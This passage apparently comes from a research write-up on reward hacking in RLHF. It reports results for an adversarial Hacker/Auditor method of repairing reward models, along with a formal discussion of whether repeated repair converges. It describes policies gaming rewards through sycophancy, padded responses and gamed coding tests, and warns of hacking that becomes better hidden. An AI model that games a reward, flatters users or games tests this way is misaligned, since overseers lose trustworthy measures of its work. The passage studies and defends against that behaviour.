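where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate that the response is genuine. Among high-scoring responses, $A$ averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, a response at the first average keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps 4%. (This makes sense only for positive scores. Multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 would make a bad response look much better.)

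These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Sycophancy, % | Helpfulness score | Response length in the length test, tokens | Gamed coding tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 |
| PPO, original reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 |
| PPO, Adv-RM's repair | 47.6 | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4 |
| PPO, reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 |
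| PPO, Auditor's discount | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 |

Examples from the Hacker repaired the reward model better than Adv-RM's did, with a small loss of helpfulness. This supports the idea that the source of the examples matters. Contrary to the guess above, the more natural exploits were more useful here. Retraining on the Hacker's examples removed about 73% of the rise in sycophancy, while the Auditor removed about 93%.

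The Auditor's remaining advantage over retraining more likely comes from using information in activations that a single score discards, or from the true-goal checks on its training examples, than from acting throughout training, as Beigi and colleagues suggest. They call retraining a one-time fix that a policy can get around, but the Auditor is also a one-time fix, because it is frozen while the policy trains. They argue that an Auditor trained against a Hacker trained to find exploits will withstand an ordinary policy. That is plausible, but they don't report training a new Hacker against the finished system. In one variant, where the Hacker optimized the gated reward during the game, its yield of verified exploits was still 0.44, compared with 0.71 for the usual objective.

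The Auditor generalized to biases it wasn't trained on. Training it only on sycophancy cut average length from 347 tokens to 178, and training it only on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. This suggests that bias substitution isn't automatic, since suppressing one feature didn't push the policy toward the other. The Auditor transferred less well to the gaming of coding tests, and the method may miss exploits that come from flaws in the preference data.

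### What convergence would require

There is a formal version of the hope that repair eventually finishes. Wolf and colleagues borrow it from the theory of predictions that change what they predict. Let $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ be the distribution of responses from a policy optimized against a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The reward model is "performatively stable" if

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big],$$

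where $\ell$ is the training loss. In words, retraining on the new policy's responses gives the same reward model back. Repeated retraining provably converges to such a point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the responses change only gradually with the reward model. The last condition generally fails, because a small change in the reward can produce a very different policy.

Even a stable reward model wouldn't necessarily have the intended invariance. If the final policy pads every answer by the same amount, its responses contain no comparison between padded and concise text, so retraining on them can leave a preference for padding unchanged. Labels that favor flattery would also produce a stable reward model that favors flattery. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that a policy and its evaluator can converge on a form of hacking that is only better hidden.

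Two rounds of repair can't show how quickly later rounds will shrink the remaining exploits. Suppose each round removes the exploit with the largest undeserved bonus and creates no new ones. In one reward model, the bonuses are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, halving each time. In another, the $k$-th bonus is $2/k$, which gives 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 and so on. The first two rounds remove the same bonuses in both models. After ten repairs, the largest remaining bonus is 0.002 in the first model and 0.18 in the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.002 hardly affects the policy, but a bonus of 0.18 still multiplies a response's relative odds by about six.

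To show that repairing the reward converges, researchers would therefore need much more than a failed attack. They would need to see the undeserved bonus shrink over many rounds, under a search at least as strong each time as in the round before. The search should include methods that played no part in the repair. Old exploits should keep failing when retested on every later reward model, and padding or trimming the newest policy's responses should change the score less and less. Researchers should also measure the true reward from outside the loop and check features that nobody has targeted.

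Results from other kinds of reward suggest that the trend can be slow. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) patched the rules of five simulated environments for 100 rounds, and new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Later outputs often reused the same exploit while complying with the wording of the patch. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) suppressed hacking during GRPO with a small number of checks by a strong verifier, but only over windows of 40 steps. Response length drifted during that time, which the metrics that guided the study did not capture.

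Repairing a reward can still be worthwhile when the repairs don't converge. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write grading rubrics for medical tasks, attack each rubric with a deliberately useless answer, and revise the rubric up to twice. In 247 of 293 cases, a new attack beat the rubric after its first repair. Among the tasks whose rubrics were rewritten before training, only 22% ended with the honest answer ahead by the required margin. But the useless answer's average lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01, and adding the repeated attacks and repairs raised the trained policy's score from 0.506 to 0.533 on a benchmark written by physicians.
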